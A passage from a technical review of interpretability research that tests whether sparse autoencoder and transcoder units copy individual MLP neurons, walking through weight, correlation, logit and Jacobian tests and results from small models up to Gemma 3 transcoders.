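$$n\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j^4 - 3.$$

If we rotated the activation space at random, the coefficients would look normally distributed and score about zero. A high score is therefore evidence that the neuron axes are special. A unit that exactly copies one neuron in a layer of 2,048 scores about 2,040.

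A moderately high kurtosis is weak evidence that a unit copies a neuron. If ten neurons each account for 3% of a unit's squared weight and the remaining 70% is random, the kurtosis is about 17. A unit with a single coefficient of 0.3 and random values elsewhere scores about 16, so kurtosis hardly distinguishes the two, and neither unit is close to being a copy. Differences in scale between neurons also raise the score. If a tenth of the neurons typically have coefficients three times as large as the rest, otherwise random directions score about 5.

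### Comparing activity and effects

We can also compare activations instead of weights, by running the transformer on a large sample of text and finding the neuron whose activations correlate best with the unit's. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so this test correctly picks out neuron P in the example above.

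This is probably why Bricken and colleagues trusted activation correlations more than weights. In earlier experiments, they had found rare cases where the best-correlated neuron looked similar to the unit but the neuron with the largest coefficient didn't. They suggest that differences in activation scale might explain this. A list of coefficients also can't rule out that many neurons with sizeable coefficients mostly cancel out, leaving the unit as only a sharper version of one neuron. Correlation would help detect this, because the unit's activity would still resemble that neuron's.

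For pairs of SAE units, the two kinds of test usually agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs trained on GPT-2 and reports that, among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounts for 87% of the variance in activation similarity. The tests may agree less when comparing a unit with a neuron, because neurons can have very different scales.

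A low correlation doesn't prove that a unit's direction differs from the neuron's. Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a unit fires on a smaller fraction $q$, always when the neuron is active. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{p}}$$

when both are rare. A unit that fires on a tenth of the neuron's tokens therefore has a correlation of only about 0.32 with it, even if its decoder direction lies exactly along the neuron.

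A unit can also correlate highly with a neuron without copying it. For example, if two neurons always fire together at equal strength, a unit halfway between them correlates perfectly with both.

| Unit | Largest coefficient | Best correlation with a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 |
| Points along a neuron but fires on a tenth of its tokens | 1 | 0.32 |
| Halfway between two neurons that always fire together | 0.71 | 1 |
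| Arabic unit in the P and Q example | 0.995, for Q | 1, with P |

Checking the encoder as well as the decoder catches some of these cases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts a transcoder unit as a match only if both its encoder and decoder directions have a high cosine with the same neuron. The unit from the earlier example, with decoder direction (1, 0) and encoder direction (1, −2), would fail this test at a threshold of 0.6 because its encoder has a cosine of 0.45 with the neuron.

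Researchers have not agreed on how high a correlation must be to count as a match. Anthropic later said that units from a larger model had no strongly correlated neuron, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* said the correlations seemed "remarkably high". A claim that units do or don't match neurons needs to give the correlation and a baseline to compare it with.

We can also start from the concept instead of the unit. If a unit responds to Arabic script, we can search for neurons whose most strongly activating texts contain Arabic script. This would find a dedicated Arabic neuron even if the SAE had missed it. The search only works if software can recognise the concept, and it can overlook a neuron that fires moderately on Arabic but more strongly on something else. It can also make a neuron look too specific, because, as Bricken and colleagues warn, many polysemantic neurons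 appear monosemantic if we look only at their top examples.

The last test compares how the unit and the neuron affect the model's predictions. A transformer gives every candidate next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, we can multiply a unit's decoder direction by the down-projection and the later output weights to estimate how much the unit raises or lowers each logit. We can repeat the calculation with the neuron's axis and correlate the two lists of effects over the whole vocabulary. This test ignores any part of the decoder direction in the null space of the down-projection, which the weight tests count in full.

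Units that promote similar tokens can fire on different inputs. Two of the base64 units that Bricken and colleagues studied promote largely the same tokens, but one fires mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. The digit unit promotes digits much less than the letter unit does, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

Units in two different transformers can be similar even when their effects on logits are not. The Arabic-script unit and its counterpart in a second transformer have an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects on logits have a correlation of only 0.23. Both units clearly promote Arabic tokens, but thousands of small, apparently random effects on other tokens dominate the calculation. In the most extreme case, two units have an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their effects. Both respond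 to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE and predict the full stop that follows it, but their effects have little else in common. This is less of a problem when comparing a unit with a neuron in the same transformer, since an exact copy would have the same small effects.

### The Arabic-script unit

Bricken and colleagues applied most of these tests to unit A/1/3450, from their SAE with 4,096 units. The unit responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text. To measure this response, they scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit fires. That share is 25% when the unit is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5.

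The unit doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where another unit fires instead. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character in two, the unit usually fires only on the second part, and a different unit fires on the first. Its activations still correlate at 0.74 with the score for Arabic script over 40 million tokens.

In a search for an Arabic neuron, only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic script among its top 20 examples. One of that neuron's examples was in Arabic script, 18 were in English, and one was in Cyrillic.

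The decoder weights also count against a copy. The 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, the three largest of which are negative, limit how closely the unit can point along any neuron. Let $p$ be its largest positive coefficient. Three negative coefficients are at least as large in magnitude, and if $p$ is at least 0.1, another 23 coefficients also reach 0.1. Because the squares add up to 1,

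$$4p^2 + 23\times 0.1^2 \le 1,$$

so $p$ is at most 0.44. The unit therefore can't reach even the cosine of 0.59 that corresponds to Nanda's threshold.

The neuron with the most similar activations is A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text it fires on. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean, and its effects on Arabic tokens are close to zero, tending to be very slightly positive. Bricken and colleagues think such a mixture makes sense under superposition. A text is usually in one language at a time, so features for different languages can share a neuron because they are rarely active together.

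The tests agree, and each covers a weakness in the other. A unit that pointed along neuron 489 but fired only on the Arabic tokens that activate that neuron could also produce the low similarity in activity, but the coefficients rule this out. The coefficients could be misleading if a dedicated Arabic neuron had a very small scale, but the correlation test would have found it. Bricken and colleagues conclude that someone who studied only the neurons would effectively never see this unit.

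### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

The other three case studies are shorter. The last column below gives each unit's correlation with the most similar SAE unit from a second transformer, which had the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

| Unit responds to | Most correlated neuron | Correlation with that neuron | Correlation with the best unit from the second transformer |
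|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 489 | Minimal, no figure given | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 67 | No figure given | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 470 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 489 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The second transformer, which was trained separately, helps show how low these correlations are. The base64 and Hebrew units each correlate much more strongly with a unit from that model than with any neuron in their own.

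For the DNA unit, the weight and activity tests pick different neurons. The activity test picks neuron 67, which correlates best with the unit, but DNA accounts for only a very small fraction of that neuron's activity. The weight test picks neuron 227, which has the largest coefficient, but its top examples contain no DNA. The Hebrew unit's best match is neuron 489 again, and a search of every neuron's top examples found no characters from the main Hebrew block.

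The evidence is weakest for base64. Neuron 470 responds notably to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. A correlation of 0.18 is roughly what we'd expect from a unit that fires on 3% of the tokens that activate a neuron and on no others, whatever the unit's decoder direction. The result rules out a unit that behaves like neuron 470, but we'd need the unit's coefficients to rule out one that points along the neuron and responds only to its base64 activity. A dedicated base64 neuron is possible, since Anthropic had already found one in an earlier model, whose activation function was designed to make neurons more monosemantic.

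Bricken and colleagues chose all four units by hand because software can easily recognise Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64. They wanted to show that at least some SAE units are not neurons, and four examples are enough for that. But we can't estimate from these examples how common such units are. These four may be less likely than most units to match a neuron, because in a layer with only 512 neurons, one is unlikely to be reserved for something as rare as Hebrew text or DNA.

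### How many units look like neurons?

Nanda's replication covers a whole SAE with 16,384 units. He trained it on MLP activations from 2 billion tokens, with an L1 coefficient of 0.003. The activations came from gelu-1l, a transformer trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions recovered 92% of the loss, compared with 25% for replacing them with their average.

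Nanda excluded the ultra-rare units, which made up about 60% of the total. That leaves roughly 6,500, which he sorted by how their squared decoder weight is distributed:

| Category | Condition | Share of the units |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | The top ten neurons together hold less than 35% | 92.1% |
| Dominated by one neuron | The top neuron holds more than 35% and the next nine less than 10% | 3.9% |
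| Spread over about ten neurons | Everything else | 4.0% |

This surprised Nanda, who had expected many units to depend on only a few neurons. One reason was that only a few neurons fire on any given input, so a single neuron or a small group should make a useful dictionary entry.

Nanda calls his measure crude. A unit that only just qualifies as dominated by one neuron can have more than half of its squared weight outside the top ten neurons. A unit with 50% of its squared weight on one neuron and 20% on the next nine falls into the third category, although its cosine with the top neuron is 0.71. No dense unit can have a cosine above 0.59 with any neuron, so between 3.9% and 7.9% of units, or roughly 250 to 520, exceed that level. Even if each of these matched a different neuron, at least three quarters of the neurons would have no match at this threshold.

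Almost all units nevertheless had clearly higher kurtosis than a random normal baseline. This is compatible with the first result because a dense unit can be more concentrated than a random direction. In a random direction over 2,048 neurons, the top ten neurons account for about 5% of the squared weight. A unit where they account for 30% still counts as dense, but that share is about six times as large. Nanda concludes that the neuron basis is still privileged even though most units aren't close to a single neuron. Some of the extra kurtosis could come from differences in scale between neurons, which his baseline doesn't include.

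At the other extreme, the kurtosis reached about 1,700. If a single neuron accounts for that value, its coefficient must be about 0.95, so this SAE probably contains at least one near copy of a neuron. Nanda also examined the first eight units that were not ultra-rare. Six seemed interpretable, and one of these, which responds to headlines and title case, was dominated by a single neuron. Some fairly dense units were interpretable too, but he didn't study whether interpretability depends on how many neurons a unit uses.

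A bug may have affected these results. Nanda removed the part of each gradient that would change a decoder direction's length but didn't reset the lengths to 1, so they drifted. This changed how strongly the L1 penalty acted on each unit, which could have affected the directions the SAE learned. The calculation of the shares is still sound because they don't depend on length.

### Could noise hide the neurons?

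Nanda also couldn't rule out that the learned directions contain a lot of noise and that the true directions use far fewer neurons. We can estimate how much noise this would require.

Suppose a feature's true direction is a single neuron, and the SAE learns that direction plus random noise spread over the other 2,047. For the unit to count as dense, the true neuron's share of the squared weight must fall to about 32%, because the nine largest noise coefficients supply the other 3%. The noise then makes up 68%, and the learned direction is about 55 degrees from the true one. Noise this large in most units would make the reconstruction poor, unless other units corrected the errors. The 92% of loss recovered is therefore some evidence against noise this large in most units, but it isn't conclusive, because about three quarters of random noise would fall in the null space of the down-projection,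 where it can't affect the model's predictions.

Most of the dense units are therefore probably not single-neuron directions with noise added. Noise is a more serious problem when estimating how many neurons a unit uses. If the true direction is spread evenly over 50 neurons, the top ten hold only 20% of the squared weight, so the unit counts as dense even without noise. A little noise would give it small coefficients on all 2,048 neurons, and Nanda's categories couldn't distinguish it from a unit that really uses them all.

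Training again with a different random seed is a more direct check. If two runs each learned the true direction plus independent noise, and each learned direction had a cosine of 0.57 with the true one, the learned directions would have a cosine of about $0.57^2\approx 0.32$ with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) makes such comparisons on the MLP output of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The average cosine between matched units falls as the number of units grows and rises with longer training, as we'd expect if training gradually removes noise. Low agreement can come from noise or from the two runs finding different features.

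*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that transcoder units that match no neuron recur less reliably between seeds. Nanda's concern may therefore apply mostly to dense units. The four units in the case studies are less worrying, since each has a close counterpart in a second transformer. But that comparison uses activations, which depend on the encoder, so the decoder directions could still be noisy. Bricken and colleagues attribute the many small disagreements between the Arabic units' effects on logits to interference in the transformers, though noise in the decoder directions might produce similar disagreements.

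A reader of Nanda's post suggested another experiment, penalising the encoder weights so that each unit uses fewer neurons and checking whether reconstruction gets worse. If it didn't, the extra neurons would probably be unnecessary. Nanda replied that he hadn't tried it.

### Early results from deeper models

Logan Smith tested one unit in a multilayer model before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023), he trained SAEs on the 2,048 MLP activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M. The unit he tested responds to the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. A separately trained SAE learned almost the same decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

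To estimate how many neurons the unit uses, Smith took the ten examples that activate it most strongly and counted the neurons that were active in all ten. Many were above zero, but only three were above 0.5. Because some neurons might have a small range, he also compared each neuron with its own usual activity and found 60 that were above their 80th percentile in every example. After looking at the decoder weights too, he estimated that the unit uses between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred.

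The ten examples are all mathematical text, so some of these neurons may be responding to other things the examples have in common. The count is therefore only a rough guide to how many neurons are active along with the unit.

Smith's more informative comparison case is another of his SAEs, which seemed to have learned the identity, that is, to have copied the neurons. Most of its units correlated above 0.3 with only one neuron. In the unit he examined closely, one decoder weight was 2.9 and none of the others exceeded 0.04, and he couldn't work out what the unit responded to. So training can produce the copying solution, and these tests can detect it. Smith chose the dollar-sign unit because it wasn't a copy, so it isn't evidence of how common non-copying units are.

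Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs on the MLP layers of Pythia-70M and describe the results as mixed. Many units were more interpretable than the neurons, but large numbers were dead even without an L1 penalty. They attribute this to the nonlinearity, which leaves much of the activation space empty, so a unit can easily get stuck where it rarely fires. Using separate encoder and decoder weights reduced the number of dead units.

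An SAE's live units can be more interpretable than the average neuron and still be copies of neurons. This would happen if the SAE copied only the most interpretable neurons and left its other units dead. To rule this out, we'd have to compare the units' directions or activations with those of individual neurons, as Smith did for his dollar-sign unit.

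## How often learned units match neurons in larger models

Nanda's and Smith's counts come from very small transformers. Dunefsky and colleagues thought that an SAE unit usually combines a very large number of neurons. This was one of their reasons for using transcoders, since tracing how one SAE unit affects another through an MLP layer could mean following every neuron in between. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and found that many of the most active units are near copies of single neurons.

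### Splitting a gated neuron in two

All of these models have gated neurons. If a neuron's two projections of the layer's input are $g=\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{h}$ and $u=\mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{h}$, its activation is

$$a=\sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. A ReLU neuron is never negative, but a gated neuron is strongly negative when $g$ is large and $u$ is well below zero. For large positive $g$, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so

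$$a\approx g\,u=\tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\big].$$

The activation is therefore large and positive when the input points along $\mathbf{w}_g+\mathbf{w}_u$, and large and negative when it points along $\mathbf{w}_g-\mathbf{w}_u$. For example, when $g=3$, the activation is about 9 if $u=3$ and about −9 if $u=-3$.

For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two units. The positive half has encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_g+\mathbf{w}_u$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the neuron's output column. The negative half has encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_g-\mathbf{w}_u$ and decoder direction $-\mathbf{v}$. The two encoder directions are at right angles whenever $\mathbf{w}_g$ and $\mathbf{w}_u$ have the same length. In Gemma 3 4B, strong activations were positive about as often as negative, and the directions that triggered them roughly agreed with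 this approximation.

A transcoder unit counts as neuron-aligned if its encoder and decoder both match the same neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski usually set the cosine similarity threshold at 0.6 or 0.7, which separates the cluster of close matches from the other units. Chance matches are unlikely to reach this threshold. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer and a 2,560-dimensional residual stream, and a random direction's closest match among that many random neurons would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1.

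The criterion is still looser than the word "copy" suggests. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of a unit's squared length is perpendicular to the neuron's direction. A unit that used only $\mathbf{w}_g$ could also pass on the encoder side, because its cosine with the two encoder directions combined would be 0.71 if $\mathbf{w}_g$ and $\mathbf{w}_u$ were perpendicular and equally long.

### How common the matches are

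The figures below are for four Gemma 3 transcoders from the *Gemma Scope 2* collection, each with 262,144 units. The third and fourth columns are for the layer two thirds of the way through each model, at a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the layers, at a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Neuron-aligned share of units | Their share of activations | Share of activations, second half of the model |
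|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The share of neuron-aligned units rises steadily with model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the larger models having more neurons to copy while the transcoders stay the same size. That can explain only part of the rise, because the largest model has about three times as many neurons per layer as the smallest, but its transcoder has about six times as many neuron-aligned units. These 97,000 units outnumber the 43,008 half-neurons they could match, so some half-neurons must each match several units.

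The rise in the share of activations depends on the layer and threshold. The 12B model has the lowest share when it is averaged over many layers at the stricter threshold. This average ranges from 14% to 59% across all 13 transcoders.

For 11 of the 13 transcoders, neuron-aligned units account for a larger share of the activity in the second half of the model than in the first. The share is lower in the second half for the transcoders of Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 3 4B, these units account for almost none of the activity in the first layers and more than half from the middle of the model onward. One possible explanation for the lower share in early layers is that neurons there are more polysemantic and therefore less useful to copy.

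The share of units that match neurons also depends heavily on how many units the researcher chose. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders of several sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted matches at a threshold of 0.7. They found 8,100 neuron-aligned units among 32,000, 14,200 among 256,000 and 11,500 among a million, so the share fell from about 25% to 5% and then 1%. The number of matches levels off because a layer with 10,240 neurons has only 20,480 half-neurons to copy.

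The fraction of neurons that have a match is a more stable measure. Based on decoder directions alone, 78% of the neurons in layer 22 had a match in the smallest of these transcoders and 93% in the two largest. The fraction can be much lower even when a transcoder has almost enough units to copy every neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 262,144 units on Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small blocks and uses only a few of them on each token. Each layer has 131,584 neurons, so the transcoder had almost enough units to copy both halves of each neuron, but only 25.6% of the neurons had a match.

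### Few units, most of the activity

In Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the units produce 63.8% of the activations. The two numbers differ because neuron-aligned units fire much more often. If a fraction $p$ of the units fire $r$ times as often as the rest, their share of all activations is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.089$, a share of 63.8% requires $r\approx 18$, or about 12 if we exclude the third of units that never fired in the sample. On an average token, 47 units are active and about 30 of them are neuron-aligned. Someone who picks units at random from the dictionary will therefore find few neuron-aligned ones, while someone who looks at which units are active on a sentence will find many.

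These units fire often compared with others in the dictionary, but less often than the neurons they match. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a neuron as firing when it was among the 32 strongest in the layer. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron-aligned unit fired 0.34 times as often as its neuron. If activity is treated as on or off, a unit and neuron with that ratio can have a correlation of at most about $\sqrt{0.34}\approx 0.58$, so a test based on correlation alone could miss many of these matches.

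They also measured how well a neuron's activation predicts whether its unit fires, using the AUC. This is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the unit fires than on a random token where it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was at least 0.977. However, the AUC can be this high even when the unit captures only part of what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 3% of tokens, always at the same strength, and the unit fires on a third of those, all with one particular meaning. The AUC is still 0.99, because the neuron is off on almost all the tokens where the unit doesn't fire.

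A learned unit needs a matching encoder, as well as a matching decoder, to activate when the neuron does. In a sample of pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.8, the median AUC was about 0.998 when the encoder cosine was also above 0.85, but only about 0.61 when it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Units in this lower range produce nearly the same output as the neuron, but mostly at other times.

### The Jacobian test

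A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately while computing it in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives a small example. The layer computes the absolute value of each input entry, with two ReLU neurons per entry:

$$|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on this layer recovered the neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, $\mathbf{p}=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, so that it made up 5% of the training data. This time the transcoder learned an extra unit that fires on $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$. The output is correct, and total activity is lower because one unit fires instead of three. But the layer itself has no mechanism for $\mathbf{p}$ and handles the three entries separately.

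The difference is visible in the Jacobian, the matrix that gives how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. For the first three entries at $\mathbf{p}$, the Jacobians of the layer and the extra unit are, up to scale,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first input entry raises only the first output entry in the layer, but all three with the extra unit. If we treat each matrix as a list of nine numbers, the cosine between the two is $3/(\sqrt3\cdot 3)\approx 0.58$, whereas the correct mechanism would score 1.

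A transcoder's Jacobian on a given token is the sum of $\mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{e}_i^{\top}$ over its active units, where $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are a unit's encoder and decoder directions. We can therefore leave out some units and see how the cosine between this Jacobian and the MLP layer's changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for Gemma 3 4B. The cosine was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the neuron-aligned units alone, and only about 0.05 for all the other units together. Six Gemma transcoders gave similar results in late layers, though the other units had a higher cosine in the last few layers, for unclear reasons.

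Even a score of 0.3 is low. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the layer's strongest neurons, using the same number as the transcoder's active units, the score was 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

Part of the result follows from the definitions. Each active neuron contributes one term to the MLP layer's Jacobian, so units chosen for their similarity to neurons are bound to resemble it. It is more informative that the other units contribute so little. But a low score doesn't prove that a unit is wrong. If the later layers of Olah's toy network used $\mathbf{p}$ as a single feature, the extra unit would be a sensible description of what the layer represents, yet it would still score 0.58. In general, a unit that stands for $k$ equally active neurons scores $1/\sqrt{k}$ if the neurons' input directions are at right angles to each other and so are their output directions. The score is 0.32 for 10 neurons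 and 0.05 for 400.

Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian, so even a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly. A score of 0.05 could therefore mean either that the remaining units compute something the layer doesn't or that they represent features spread over hundreds of neurons, and the Jacobian test can't distinguish these two cases.

Removing units from the computation tests their importance more directly. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for this layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 units that write to the same part of the output, 63 of them with decoder directions close to a neuron's. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 units cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

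They take the 24 units to be artifacts of incomplete training. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6% when the 24 are removed after the 63. The two groups may be partly redundant, in which case removing either one alone understates its importance.

### Where training starts

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared each unit's trained encoder direction with its random starting direction. In TopK transcoders with 262,144 units, the median cosine was close to zero for neuron-aligned units, so their trained directions had almost nothing in common with their starting ones. For the other units, the median was 0.48, and many had cosines above 0.8. Unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so much of what these other units detect comes from their random starting directions.

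Short training may be part of the reason. These transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion activation vectors for the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, and a unit that rarely fires receives few updates. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the difference in firing rates doesn't fully explain the result. The result also did not appear in a JumpReLU transcoder, where most of the units that still fired had moved far from their starting directions whether or not they matched a neuron.

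A different starting point produced far more matches. In another experiment, each unit's encoder started at the encoder direction of a randomly chosen half-neuron, with 10% noise added, and its decoder started at zero. The share of units that ended training with a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92% for encoder directions and from 12% to 93% for decoder directions.

The stricter two-sided test gives a much lower figure. In a sparser version of the experiment, with 32 active units per token, 69% of the units still failed the test. Reconstruction was slightly worse in that version, with unexplained variance rising from 19.5% to 20.9%.

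Matches after a random start are better evidence than matches after a neuron start. If a unit starts in a random direction and ends up on a neuron, the training objective must have moved it there, whereas a unit that starts on a neuron and stays close shows only that the objective did not strongly favor moving it. However, the experiment suggests that training from a random start can miss possible matches, because a solution with far more of them reconstructs the layer almost as well.

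### Units that improve on neurons: the case of "red"

Some units that don't match a single neuron are cleaner than any of the neurons they combine. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, three neurons were active on the Russian word:

| Neuron | Tokens that activate it most strongly |
|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", "transparent" and related words |
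| 7405 | Various colours, and the word "color" |
| 10102 | Words that look or sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy" |

None of the three is a neuron for "red". But a TopK transcoder trained on this layer had several units whose strongest examples were all the word "red". One of them was aligned with neuron 10102. The other two combined several neurons, and a sum of four neuron output columns approximates their decoder directions fairly well:

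$$\mathbf{d}_{28197}\approx 0.68\,\mathbf{v}_{5039}+0.38\,\mathbf{v}_{7405}+0.15\,\mathbf{v}_{10100}+0.09\,\mathbf{v}_{4137}$$

$$\mathbf{d}_{29081}\approx 0.49\,\mathbf{v}_{5039}+0.40\,\mathbf{v}_{7405}+0.21\,\mathbf{v}_{10102}+0.18\,\mathbf{v}_{10100}$$

These sums have cosines of 0.85 and 0.78 with the real decoder directions, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for neuron 5039 alone. The combination makes sense because neuron 5039's activity could mean the text is about redness or transparency, and neuron 7405's activity indicates that it is about a colour. Both units isolate the "red" cases from neuron 5039's mixed activity, and other units isolate those about transparency or visibility.

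Unit 28197 also shows why the encoder matters for counting matches. Its decoder has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with neuron 5039, so it would count as a copy at a threshold of 0.7 if only the decoder were tested, but its encoder is only weakly aligned with that neuron.

In a *Gemma Scope 2* transcoder for the same layer, the units that mattered for this prompt were instead aligned with the three neurons. The unit matching neuron 5039 responded to both "red" and "transparent", as the neuron itself does.

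The example uses a single prompt and an older transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski had trained at a slightly different point in the model, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the units that match no neuron are like this. But it does show that a unit can match no neuron without being noise.

### SAEs on the MLP output

All the results so far in this section are for transcoders. We expect their units to match neurons more often than those of SAEs on the MLP output, because a transcoder is trained to imitate the layer's computation, which the layer carries out with its neurons.

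Shabalin and Piotrowski tested two such SAEs in an appendix, both TopK with 262,144 units and 64 active per token, trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. An SAE's encoder and decoder directions are both in the output space, so they compared both sets of directions with the neurons' output columns. They also lowered the threshold to 0.5. By this standard, 4.39% of the units were neuron-aligned, and these units produced 19.2% of the activations. The table compares this with several transcoders of the same size on the same layer.

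| Sparse model | Threshold | Neuron-aligned share of units | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope 2* transcoder (JumpReLU) | 0.6 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| JumpReLU transcoder, first codebase | 0.7 | 5% | 47% |
| TopK transcoder, first codebase | 0.7 | 5% | 29% |
| TopK transcoder, second codebase | 0.7 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| TopK SAE on the MLP output | 0.5 | 4.4% | 19.2% |

The SAE appears to match neurons about as often as the last transcoder, but its threshold is lower. At the same threshold it would have fewer matches, though how many fewer is unclear. A somewhat lower threshold is reasonable for the SAE, because its encoder has to tilt to separate neurons whose output columns overlap.

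The paper's statements about SAEs on the MLP output don't quite agree. According to its discussion section, these SAEs show similar patterns. According to its limitations section, the work doesn't study such SAEs, and they learn fewer neuron-aligned units. Both sections can be partly right, because a small group of neuron-aligned units again accounts for a much larger share of the activity, but the group is probably smaller. The appendix covers only one layer of one model, which is too little to establish a general rate for SAEs.

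The transcoders in the table also differ widely from each other. In three of them, about 5% of units are neuron-aligned at the same threshold, but these units produce from 20% to 47% of the activations. The training method evidently matters a lot, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't fully explain how.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

Nanda's SAE and those for the two smallest Gemma 3 models had similar shares of units that matched neurons. Between 3.9% and 7.9% of Nanda's units had a decoder cosine above about 0.59 with some neuron, compared with 5.9% and 8.9% in the Gemma models at a threshold of 0.6. Nanda also found that 92% of the units were spread over many neurons, but this is a share of units, not of activity, so the units that match neurons could still produce most of the activity.

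He didn't report how much of the activity these units produced. If they fired 12 times as often as his other units, as in Gemma 3 4B, they'd have produced between a third and a half of it. So even when most of a dictionary's units match no neuron, the units that do can produce a large part of its activity.

The choice of threshold can change the result just as much. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the decoder directions of a 16,384-unit transcoder with the 9,216 neurons in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found that 66% of the units had a cosine below 0.3 with every neuron, and 3.2% had a cosine above 0.9 with at least one. The other 31% fell in between, so a threshold of 0.6 could have counted anywhere from 3% to 34% of the units as matches. According to their formula, they used the largest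 positive cosine. This would miss a unit that copies the negative half of a gated neuron, because the unit's decoder direction points opposite to the neuron's.

At most a quarter of the neurons could have had a match in Nanda's SAE, compared with 78% at a stricter threshold in the smallest TopK transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. This difference remains after we allow for counting and thresholds. The number of units can't explain it either, because both dictionaries had about three units per neuron, excluding Nanda's ultra-rare units.

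The type of dictionary probably accounts for some of the gap, because transcoders have to imitate the neurons' computation and the SAEs on the MLP output seem to have fewer matches. But Nanda's SAE took a third kind of input, the MLP activations. The 2026 comparison doesn't include an SAE like that, so we can't tell how often one would match neurons in a large model.

Gating may also matter. Each gated neuron has two directions that a learned unit could match, and its activations are mostly near zero with occasional large values in either direction. When a few neurons dominate a layer's activity, copying them takes only a few active units. Nanda's model had ungated GELU neurons, and Bricken and colleagues' models had ReLU neurons. All the models in the 2026 comparison are gated, so it can't separate the effect of gating from that of size.

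The layer may also explain the difference. A one-layer transformer's only MLP layer has to do what both the early and late layers do in a larger model, and most of the matches are in the late layers. Larger models also have more neurons per layer, so they can more easily use one for a narrow purpose, such as responding to the Hebrew text or DNA in Bricken and colleagues' case studies.

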